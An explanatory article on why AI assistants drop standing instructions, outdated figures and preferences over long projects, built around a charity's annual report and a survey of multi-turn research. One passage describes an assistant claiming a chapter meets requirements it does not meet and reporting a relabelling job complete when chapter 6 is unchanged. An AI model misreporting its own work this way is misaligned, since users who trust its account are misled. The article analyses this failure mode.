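# Why AI assistants lose track of preferences, instructions and project context in long work

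## What an assistant must keep track of in a long project

An AI assistant, such as the widely used ChatGPT from OpenAI or Claude from Anthropic, is a program built around a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. People at first used assistants mostly to answer single questions. They now also use them for whole projects, such as a piece of software, a thesis or a grant application, which can take hundreds of exchanges over several weeks.

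Long projects depend on decisions that people make early and then stop mentioning, such as how to format dates, who the readers are and which figures are final. Assistants do not reliably keep track of these decisions. They drop instructions they had been following, work from requirements the user has since revised, follow preferences the user no longer has and ignore the project's existing conventions. Unlike a forgetful colleague, a language model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so any continuity the user experiences comes from the product around it.

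### An annual report over three weeks

A charity's communications officer, for example, might spend three weeks writing a 40-page annual report with an assistant. The assistant can open and edit files in a folder that holds the draft, the accounts and earlier annual reports.

In the first message, the officer asks for British spelling throughout. This is a standing instruction, a rule that should hold for every later turn. (A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply, including any actions the assistant takes.) The officer also prefers each chapter to give the summary before the detail, and shows this preference mainly by moving the summary to the top of the first two drafts. In week two, the finance team cuts the budget figure from £2.4 million to £2.1 million, which changes a requirement midway through the project. Finally, the earlier reports follow an unwritten convention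 of numbering tables by chapter, as in "Table 3.2", and putting the title above the table. The assistant can find this convention only in those reports.

Each of the four reaches the assistant by a different route, which has a lot to do with how each gets lost.

### What the model receives

When the officer sends a message, the product assembles one long text, passes it to the model and gets a continuation back. For the next message, it sends the whole text again with the latest exchange added at the end. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes Claude's developer interface as stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes requests to the company's models as "independent and stateless". Anthropic even lets developers write the assistant's earlier replies themselves and insert them into the history,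 and the model has no record of its own that could contradict them.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so the developer doesn't have to send it again. The model still has to process it, and when a developer chains stored responses together, OpenAI bills for all the earlier input again at each step.

A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request takes up room in the window, including instructions, messages, documents, images, tool results and tool descriptions. The model's answer takes up room too. What the model learned in training lies outside the window and stays available, so it can spell "colour" in any conversation. But the officer's preference for that spelling has to be in the window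 every time.

Most current Claude models have a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and Anthropic puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages of text. At that rate, the finished annual report is about 16,000 tokens long and would fit in the window about sixty times. The work on the report fills the window, because every redraft, every spreadsheet the assistant opens and every reply also stays in the history.

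At turn 1 the context window already holds a good deal of text that the officer did not type. It contains the system prompt, which is the instructions that the developer or the product places before the conversation. It may also contain notes from earlier work and an instruction file, a text file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of a session. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares this file to the briefing for a capable new teammate on the first morning. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant: 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project instruction file, 680 for stored notes, nearly 1,200 for other start-up material and 45 for the user's first request.

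Claude Code is an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files or run commands. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The officer's assistant is an agent too. In a single turn it may open the accounts, read the draft, change a chapter and check the result, and the output of each step is added to the text the model reads for the next. In the Claude Code illustration, the session adds about 14,400 tokens after start-up, of which the user's two written requests account for 85.

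By turn 200, in the middle of week two, the request for British spelling lies 199 turns back. It is still there word for word if the whole conversation fits in the context window. Input that is too long for the window produces an error, so something has to be removed or shortened. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages first, in which case an instruction in the opening message is lost before anything else. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers who are short of room to keep fewer recent turns or to shorten the summary of the older ones. Claude's own apps can replace earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. A developer can also lose the rule by accident. According to OpenAI's *Text generation*, the separate instructions field in OpenAI's API applies only to the current request, so a developer who chains responses together and fills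 in the field only at turn 1 has no spelling rule at turn 2.

The officer sees none of this happen. The conversation can still be on the screen, with the spelling request at the top, even when the model doesn't receive that part. The model also receives text that doesn't appear on the screen, including the system prompt and most of what the assistant reads in files.

In week three the officer starts a new session. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and it begins without the text of earlier ones unless something carries it over. The assistant again receives the system prompt, the instruction file and any saved notes that a memory feature (a product function that stores notes about a user or project) supplies, but it no longer has the two hundred earlier turns. It can open the draft, which gives £2.1 million in chapter 2 and £2.4 million in chapter 6, but it cannot tell from the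 draft which figure came later.

A fresh window can also open in the middle of a session, when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own window. In Anthropic's illustration, the subagent loads the project's instruction file but not the conversation. It works from a task description of 120 tokens, reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a report of 420 tokens. Suppose the officer's assistant delegates chapter 5 to a subagent, and the spelling rule exists only in the conversation. Unless the task description repeats the rule, the subagent can only follow the spelling in the files it happens to open.

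For the four items in the annual report, this is roughly how things stand at each point:

| Item | Turn 1 | Turn 200 | New session |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | In the officer's first message | Far back in the conversation, in a summary, or gone | Absent unless an instruction file or a note holds it |
| Summary before detail | Not yet visible | Implied by a few of the officer's edits | Absent as a rule, though the finished chapters follow it |
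| Budget figure | £2.4 million | Both figures, the old one more often | Whatever the opened files or notes contain |
| Table labels | In old reports that nobody has opened | In the window only if the assistant opened one | In the old reports again |

### Five faults that look alike

Suppose the officer, proofreading in week three, finds "center" on page 31. The assistant had used British spelling for two weeks, and nobody told it to stop. This is instruction forgetting, in which the assistant breaks a standing instruction that it followed earlier and the user never withdrew. The term describes a symptom without specifying its cause. Across spelling, budget, tables and summaries, such failures can have at least five different causes, which need different fixes.

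The information an assistant needs may be missing from its context window. This is most likely with table labels. If the assistant never opened an earlier report, it will number the tables in some sensible way of its own, perhaps 1 to 14 straight through, and the officer will get consistent labels that are all wrong. Uploading the old reports does not fully solve this. Anthropic explains that Claude's "projects" feature, for instance, loads only the content that seems relevant to the request, so a file can belong to the project and still not be loaded for a given turn. If the information was in the window and then dropped out, the errors tend to begin at a particular point, as when British spelling changes to American after a certain turn. Anthropic lists giving an instruction only in conversation as one reason it may disappear after compaction in Claude Code.

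An assistant can also fail to use information that is in its context window. Anthropic warns that recall gets worse as the window fills, partly because the model's attention has more text to cover. This can affect instruction files too. Claude Code adds their contents as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic offers "no guarantee of strict compliance". The officer sees inconsistent work, with "colour" on page 30 and "center" on page 31, or one chapter that opens with detail between two that open with a summary. Developers and users experience both absent and unused information as context loss. A reminder may well fix either problem for a while, so its success is weak evidence of which one occurred.

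The old budget figure is a different problem, because here the assistant uses information that is outdated. A correction in a conversation does not erase the original. After the change in week two, the context window may still contain £2.4 million in the original brief, two drafts of the finance chapter and a chart title, while £2.1 million appears in a single message. The officer then finds the old figure in a chapter that the assistant wrote after the change. A proofreader can easily miss it because it is precise, well formatted and consistent with other pages.

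Notes from earlier sessions go stale in the same way. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a user who once mentioned being in Singapore and is now back home in California. The user asks for take-out that is still open tonight and gets a list of places that serve food in Singapore at 5:19 on a Sunday morning. Instruction files can also keep a rule that the user has replaced elsewhere. Anthropic says that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The officer might then find both budget figures in the same document.

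For preferences, the slow version of this is preference drift, a growing mismatch between what the user wants now and what the assistant provides. The user's preference may have changed, as when the officer has come to like a short story at the head of each chapter but the assistant keeps supplying summaries. Or the officer may still want summaries while the assistant has gone back to putting detail first. The officer is dissatisfied in both cases, but updating a stored note would help only in the first.

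An assistant can also state a requirement correctly but fail to act on it. For example, it may say that a chapter now has British spelling and a summary at the top when the chapter actually begins with three paragraphs of detail. Or it may draw up a plan that includes relabelling every table, then report the job complete with the tables in chapter 6 unchanged. A user who reads only the assistant's message will miss the contradiction between the message and the work.

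An assistant can also go wrong by applying a remembered preference where it doesn't belong. Say the officer asks for an appendix that goes through the audit step by step, with no summary. The assistant puts a summary at the top anyway, because every chapter so far has had one and a stored note records that the officer likes them. The officer still wants summaries in the rest of the report, so the preference is not outdated, but the assistant has let it override the explicit request for this appendix. Sometimes the assistant even cites the preference as its reason.

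Asking an open question, such as which instructions and figures the assistant is using for the chapter, helps to tell these apart. If the answer omits the spelling rule, the rule is probably missing from the context window. If the answer gives £2.4 million, the assistant is working from outdated information. A leading question such as "didn't I want British spelling?" is a poor test because it puts the rule back into the window, and the assistant will very likely agree whether or not the rule was there before.

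Some products let the user check what information the assistant is using. Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files it loaded at the start. According to Anthropic, if a file that should be on the list is missing, Claude cannot see it. Below a reply, ChatGPT can show the past chats, notes and files that contributed to it, which may reveal an outdated note or a preference that overrode a request. This list can be incomplete, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

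The officer can't use the question or the lists to tell a rule that went unused from one that the assistant understood but didn't act on, because in both cases the rule is in the context window and the assistant can recite it when asked. The best evidence is a mention of the rule in the original reply, before the assistant broke it. If the reply doesn't mention the rule, the officer has no good way to tell which happened.

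## Giving a request in pieces and changing it midway

The communications officer never wrote a full specification for the annual report, and few people would. A request for one chapter might start as "draft the finance chapter", with the details added over the next few turns: the readers are donors, the limit is 800 words, and the figures come from this year's accounts. Assistants do worse with a request given this way than with the same request in one message, even though the conversation is still short and everything they need is in the context window. Changing the request along the way usually makes the results worse still.

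### Splitting one request over several turns

Most research on this builds on an experiment in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). The paper first appeared in May 2025 and, according to Microsoft's page for it, won a best-paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers took tasks with answers that a program can grade and had a model split each task into "shards" that carry one piece of information each. They then reviewed every set of shards by hand. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to stockpile 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later turns, one per turn.

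A simulated user, usually another model, reveals at most one piece of the request (a shard) per turn, choosing the one that best fits the assistant's last reply. The grader scores each complete answer the assistant gives, and the best one in the conversation counts. This favours the split version, since an assistant that gets the whole request at once has only one try.

The researchers used six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries in SQL, calls to software tools, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents with citations. They ran 15 models ten times on each request in each setting, more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total.

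Scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms when the request came in pieces, so a score of 90 would become about 55. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, went from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bullet list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into just two pieces caused a large drop.

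Because they ran every conversation ten times, the researchers could check whether the models had become less able or just more erratic. For a request that a model attempts N times, with scores S₁ to S_N between 0 and 100, they define:

- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

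They then average each number over all the requests.

Suppose a model attempts ten requests ten times each. When each request comes in a single message, the model always succeeds on nine and always fails on the other. Average performance is 90, aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 0. When the requests come in pieces, average performance drops to 60. The model might now always succeed on six requests and always fail on four, so aptitude falls to 60 and unreliability stays at 0. It could also succeed in six of ten runs on three requests, in seven of ten on six others, and never on the last. Aptitude would then stay at 90, but unreliability would rise to 90.

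The real results looked much more like the erratic case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split request were typically about 50 points apart. A model can still fail often despite the small loss of aptitude. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on that request, but the officer normally gets only one run.

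### Early guesses and the assistant's own replies

Laban and colleagues searched their logs for causes and found that assistants tended to give a full answer before they had the full request, filling the gaps with assumptions. In the maths and Python conversations, average performance was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

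Assistants also relied on their own earlier answers, patching an old attempt when they should have dropped its assumptions. Their answers got longer with each attempt in most of the tasks the researchers measured, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. This compares runs of the same request by the same model, so the request's difficulty can't explain the gap, but the comparison of early and late answers doesn't control for difficulty.

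In the summary task, where new documents arrived at every turn, assistants cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often than those from the beginning or end. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from turns two and three.

Logs provide only correlational evidence. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on finished split conversations. They replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

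The average gain across all tasks was only 2.7 points, because some tasks improved and others got worse. Tool calls gained 22.3 points and Python lost 13.3, presumably because an earlier reply in a coding conversation often contains a program worth keeping. Some answers would change on any rerun, but in a check on 40 selected conversations with one small model, blanking the replies did far better than just regenerating the last answer. So an assistant's earlier replies cause some of the failures. If the officer's assistant drafts the finance chapter for trustees at turn 1, that draft is still in the context window when the assistant writes for donors at turn 4.

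Some requests can be split up without making the result worse. Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither lost quality, because a model can translate each pair of sentences mostly on its own. The officer can probably send chapters one by one for proofreading. Problems are more likely when each new detail changes the whole answer.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the simulated user is too passive, because it lets the assistant's wrong assumptions stand where a real person would object. They attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, and recovered a good part of it by having a "mediator" rewrite the user's messages first. Laban and colleagues think that their test, if anything, understates the problem,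 since real conversations are messier and real users may never supply every detail. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. The first suggests that 39% is too high and the second that it is too low, so it is a poor estimate of what ordinary users lose.

Newer models still do worse when a request arrives in pieces, but the drop is smaller. Li and colleagues reran the six tasks and found gaps of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, against 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) splits up questions that an assistant must answer by searching a collection of documents. Across ten models, answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

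The average also hides large differences between tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of the original split requests. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 97% to 88% on Python but from 94% to 42% on database queries. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 96% to 93% on Python and from 94% to 43% on database queries. The database scores look a little suspicious because five of the eight models in the main comparison scored within one point of each other, despite differing a good deal in strength. Something in the test itself, such as how it splits the queries, may account for part of the drop.

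### Adding details, correcting them and switching tasks

In the experiments above, the user mostly wants the same thing throughout. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studies requests that change during the conversation. It describes what a user wants at any moment as a task plus its arguments, which are the details the task needs. For "find me a vegan restaurant in New York", the task is finding a restaurant and the arguments are the city and the diet.

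A user can then add to or change the request in three ways. Revealing adds a detail that was true all along, such as when the officer mentions that the chapter is for donors. Revising replaces a detail, such as when the budget goes from £2.4 million to £2.1 million. Switching replaces the task but keeps some of its details, such as when the officer asks the assistant to turn the finance chapter into a letter to a funder.

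A conversation is hard to grade when the right answer keeps changing, so the researchers build each one backwards. They take an existing task with a checkable answer and make it what the user wants at the last turn. A model then invents the earlier turns that lead to it. For a revision, it makes up a plausible wrong value that the user gives first and corrects later. For a switch, it makes up an earlier, related task that shares some details with the final one. The original grader can then grade the last answer, but nobody grades the answers before it, and the user's messages are rather formulaic.

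In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, which makes up to seven turns. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, first with the whole request in one message and then with the changes, as Tack and colleagues report them:

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
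| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77.0 → 61.0 | 53.0 → 50.0 | 80.0 → 62.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 44.0 → 30.0 | 82.0 → 70.0 |
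| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61.0 → 56.0 | 17.0 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 0.0 |

The zeros in the last column don't mean that three models forgot everything, because each model could make only 100 tool calls per turn and several, including GPT 5.1, used them all. These models used nearly all their calls to look through files and fewer than 4% to run or change code. The researchers raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more often, so the scores in the column aren't quite comparable.

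The samples are also small: 200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 searches and 50 software fixes. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% on software fixes is a difference of three tasks. The maths results are the most convincing, because the sample is larger and every model dropped by 16 to 22 points on problems it could almost always solve.

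Tack and colleagues also tried the changes separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5, with each kind of change happening twice:

| What the user does | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
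| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Strong models now do almost as well on easy maths when the user reveals details late. On search, though, late details lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%. One plausible reason is that the assistant starts searching with too few clues and fills its context window with irrelevant results. The size of the drop is uncertain, because GPT 5.1 fell only from 49% to 45% under the same conditions, and GPT 5.5 did better on search when the user also revised and switched than when the user only revealed details late.

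Switching tasks was the hardest single change for both GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 on maths and database queries. The assistant has to drop one goal while keeping some of the details that came with it. Models did even worse when the user revealed or revised something after the switch, as the officer would by asking for the funder letter and then correcting the budget.

Changing a request lowers scores much more than adding turns does. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on maths in a four-turn conversation with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% with three extra turns that only repeated earlier messages, but 82.0% with three extra turns that made new changes. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on different tasks. The average score was 0.778 out of 1 when the request came in one message, 0.734 in a long conversation where nothing changed, and 0.469 in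 an equally long one where the user replaced and withdrew requirements.

Proposing a change can lower accuracy even if the user then rejects it. Chen and colleagues had a simulated user propose a change, such as buying two bags of something instead of four, and then accept or reject it. Average accuracy over eight models was 55.4% when the request came in pieces with no change proposed, 49.9% when the user accepted a change and 47.4% when the user rejected one. The rejected option appeared in about 60% of the new wrong answers, which the researchers call "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. More discussion didn't resolve the confusion, and in a test of four models, proposing and rejecting four changes in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points.

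### Knowing the request and acting on it

An assistant could get a changed request wrong because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it can state the request correctly but still fails to carry it out. Tack and colleagues tested the first possibility by stopping GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations, asking it to state the current request, and having another model judge its answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 89% after one switch and 82% after two, so losing track is part of the problem with switches.

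To see what problems remained once tracking was no longer an issue, they used recaps, which restate what the user currently wants near the latest message. In one version, a fixed sentence told the model that, before answering, it should list the conditions that applied. In the other, the simulated user gave a perfect recap at every turn, with the current task and the latest value of every detail revealed so far.

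Both versions helped GPT 5.5 on database queries. With task switches, the perfect recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. But in every scenario, accuracy with the perfect recap stayed below the 80% that the model scored when it got the request in one message. With task switches the gap was only five points on 100 questions, but Zhang and colleagues found a much wider one on 125 tasks with another model, Qwen3.5-122B. It scored 0.367 in the changing conversation and 0.778 when it got the final request alone. Adding the exact final request to the changing conversation raised the score to 0.549, which closed less than half of the gap.

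The rest of the gap remains while the old conversation is still in the context window. Superseded details and earlier answers may keep influencing the output even with the correct request beside them, which would fit what happened when Li and colleagues blanked the earlier replies. So even if the assistant recites the current request correctly, the officer still has to check the next draft.

### What the user can do about it

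The simplest option is to restate everything in the same conversation. Laban and colleagues tested this on four of their tasks. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got the original request in one message and 59.1 when it got the request in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated every detail and told the model its earlier answers were wrong raised the lower score to 76.6. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn raised it only to 65.3.

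Restating sometimes works better than that. When Zhang and colleagues tested an agent with live tools, a full restatement at the end removed the measured loss in partial credit. In the document searches by Handa and Azad, recaps recovered the whole loss for some search systems and part of it for others. Users don't seem to need special software for this. Zhang and colleagues built a separate tracker that keeps a list of current requirements, but could not show that it beat an ordinary recap with the same computing budget.

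Starting over has stronger support. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new session. The bullet-list test, in which models kept 95.1% of their score, is good evidence for moving to a new session. But a model that misidentifies the request after a switch will also write a faulty list, so the officer should read the list before using it.

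The list should also leave out the history of the decisions. Chen and colleagues found that stating a detail and then changing it, even within a single message, lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 85.1%, compared with stating the new detail directly. Proposing a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%. So the new request should give the budget as £2.1 million and not mention £2.4 million. It should also include any draft worth keeping, because the Python answers were much worse without the earlier replies.

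The officer could also tell the assistant to ask questions before it starts. This should help, given how badly conversations with early answers turned out, but the direct evidence is weak. Laban and colleagues added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain on Python and a loss on tool calls. They didn't test an instruction to write nothing until the user has answered the model's questions, which might work better than only permitting them. Early questions also can't bring out what the user doesn't know yet, such as the finance team's later budget cut, which the officer had no idea about in week one.

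## Keeping standing instructions in force over many turns

The "center" on page 31 can appear even when the spelling rule is still in the context window and the officer has never changed it. Some rules last through a long conversation while others, given at the same moment, break within a few turns. The usual explanation, that an early rule gets a shrinking share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, is therefore at most a partial one.

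### How attention thins out

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well early instructions hold by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). Each copy had its own system prompt, so one might be told to reply in French, for example, and the other to sound very happy. To check the French speaker at a given turn, they replaced the partner's message with a fixed question about visiting London and ran a language detector on the answer. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own automatic check, and averaged the results over 200 random pairs.

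Two chatbots, both running Llama 2 70B, followed their own prompts less and less over eight turns of conversation with each other. Each also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

The researchers suspected attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. A model contains many attention heads. For each new token, every head gives each available token i a score sᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

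αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_t))

Here t is the number of tokens so far, and π, the system prompt's share of attention, is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/t, so π shrinks as the text grows, an effect called attention dilution. For example, a prompt of 500 tokens gets 500/2,000 = 25% of the attention in a text of 2,000 tokens, and 500/50,000 = 1% in a text of 50,000.

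Real scores are far from equal, and fairly small differences can offset a lot of dilution. To keep its 25% at 50,000 tokens, the prompt would need 33 times as much weight per token as the rest of the text. A score about 3.5 higher would be enough, since exp(3.5) is about 33.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured π in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B. It stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If all tokens had received equal attention scores, π would have declined smoothly with every token. To explain the pattern, they prove in a simplified model that if the vectors representing the prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone, the vectors for the text the model writes stay close to that cone. The other speaker's messages can point in new directions and draw attention away from the prompt.

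A small share of attention can still have a large influence. A head's output is the weighted sum α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_t v_t, where αᵢ is the attention weight on token i and the vector vᵢ carries what that token contributes. A weight of 1% on a large, distinctive vector can change the sum more than a total weight of 25% spread over vectors that mostly cancel out. A rule can also work indirectly. Ten replies in French make an eleventh likely, however little weight the prompt gets. The attention measurements also came from a different, much smaller model than the main drift results, and Li, Liu and colleagues present the causal link between attention and drift only as a hypothesis.

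Their remedy, split-softmax, shifts attention back to the system prompt while the model writes. It raises the prompt's share from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to make room:

- for tokens in the system prompt: αᵢ′ = αᵢ × π^k / π
- for all other tokens: αᵢ′ = αᵢ × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. For the same loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, split-softmax kept chatbots at least as close to their prompts as two alternatives did. One alternative, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, did better than split-softmax late in the conversation but worse early on.

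The officer can't use split-softmax, because only someone who runs the model can change its attention weights. The method's success is also weaker evidence for the attention explanation than it seems, since extra attention to a rule might help regardless of why the model broke it.

### How long rules last in newer models

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns." The researchers extracted rules from a large collection of logged conversations and kept 1,446 that suit many tasks, that models don't follow unprompted and that judges can agree on. They simulated 200 users with different personas, each asking 50 everyday questions, and ran every set of questions under seven schedules for giving, adding and replacing rules. This produced 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, and another model judged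 every reply.

Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the models had a single rule, given at turn 1 and never changed. It fell by 38% when they had three rules from the start, and by 63% when rules were added one at a time, up to three, though this last figure compares a turn with one rule to a turn with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%, 25% and 40% in those three cases. The other ten were open-weight models, many of them small, so the averages probably overstate the problem for the best current assistants.

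A reply counts as correct only if it follows every active rule. If a model follows each of three rules 90% of the time, independently, it follows all three 73% of the time. If the rate for each rule falls to 80%, the rate for all three falls to 51%. So the larger drop with three rules could happen even if the rules don't interfere with each other. Adding rules one by one does seem to make them harder to follow, because as soon as the third rule was added, accuracy fell below that in conversations where all three were given together.

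When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. The time since the rule appeared, or whatever has been added to the conversation since then, matters more. After each replacement, though, accuracy tended to fall faster than it had at the start.

Some of the decline may come from lost context, because the researchers dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. But lost context can't explain the 27% fall in accuracy on the schedule that mixed additions and replacements at random, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old.

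*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes EvolIF, a test in which a simulated user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, alters or removes rules. When a topic continues, the user's message highlights only the changes, so the model has to carry the other rules forward. The user gives up after three failed turns in a row, so the length of the conversation depends on how well the model performs.

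Over 150 conversations, GPT-5 lasted an average of 19.3 turns and got 14.1 of them fully correct. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 11.4 fully correct turns, and the other eight models averaged between 3.9 and 7.2. On average, 66.4% of the turns in a GPT-5 conversation were fully correct. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, and the other models did worse. This recovery rate is a harsh measure, because a conversation that ends with three failures in a row always adds two failed recoveries to the count.

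In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) built 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns around failures found in a large chatbot's logs. In one task, the user sets rules for a government notice on food safety: no question marks, at most seven uses of a common character, and exact numbers of blank lines. Between rules, the user chats about overworked civil servants and quantum computing, then asks for the final version at turn 21. Across all the tasks, the best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its answers and scored 77.2% with partial credit.

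Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary long conversation goes wrong. Their survey of real conversations is better evidence of that. Among 1,354 problem conversations from a pool already filtered for likely failures, 47.5% included one of the test's six kinds of failure. The most common was failing to carry out requirements that had accumulated over the conversation.

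### Prohibitions and required actions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that as a conversation grows longer, models become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep performing required actions. In the experiment, the model acts as an agent investigating a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules, three that require something in every reply and five that forbid something. The user then asks for specific checks and, in the longer conversations, keeps telling the agent to carry on. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks it against all eight rules. The full study has 4,416 trials with 12 models.

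In the headline result, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. The drop was measured on one prohibition, "no bullet points", in one model, Mistral Large 3, which obeyed it in 22 of 30 trials at turn 5 and 10 of 30 at turn 16. The 100% figure also comes from just one required action, including the incident number.

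Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rule at any depth in the basic version of the test. The others complied as follows at turn 5 and turn 25, in percent:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
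| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |

The ban on bullet points failed badly in two models, and the ban on code blocks failed in one. Most of the other bans held. Qwen 3.5 skipped one of the required actions more than half the time. These results are good evidence that models can follow some rules much better than others given at the same time, but much weaker evidence that prohibitions in general wear off.

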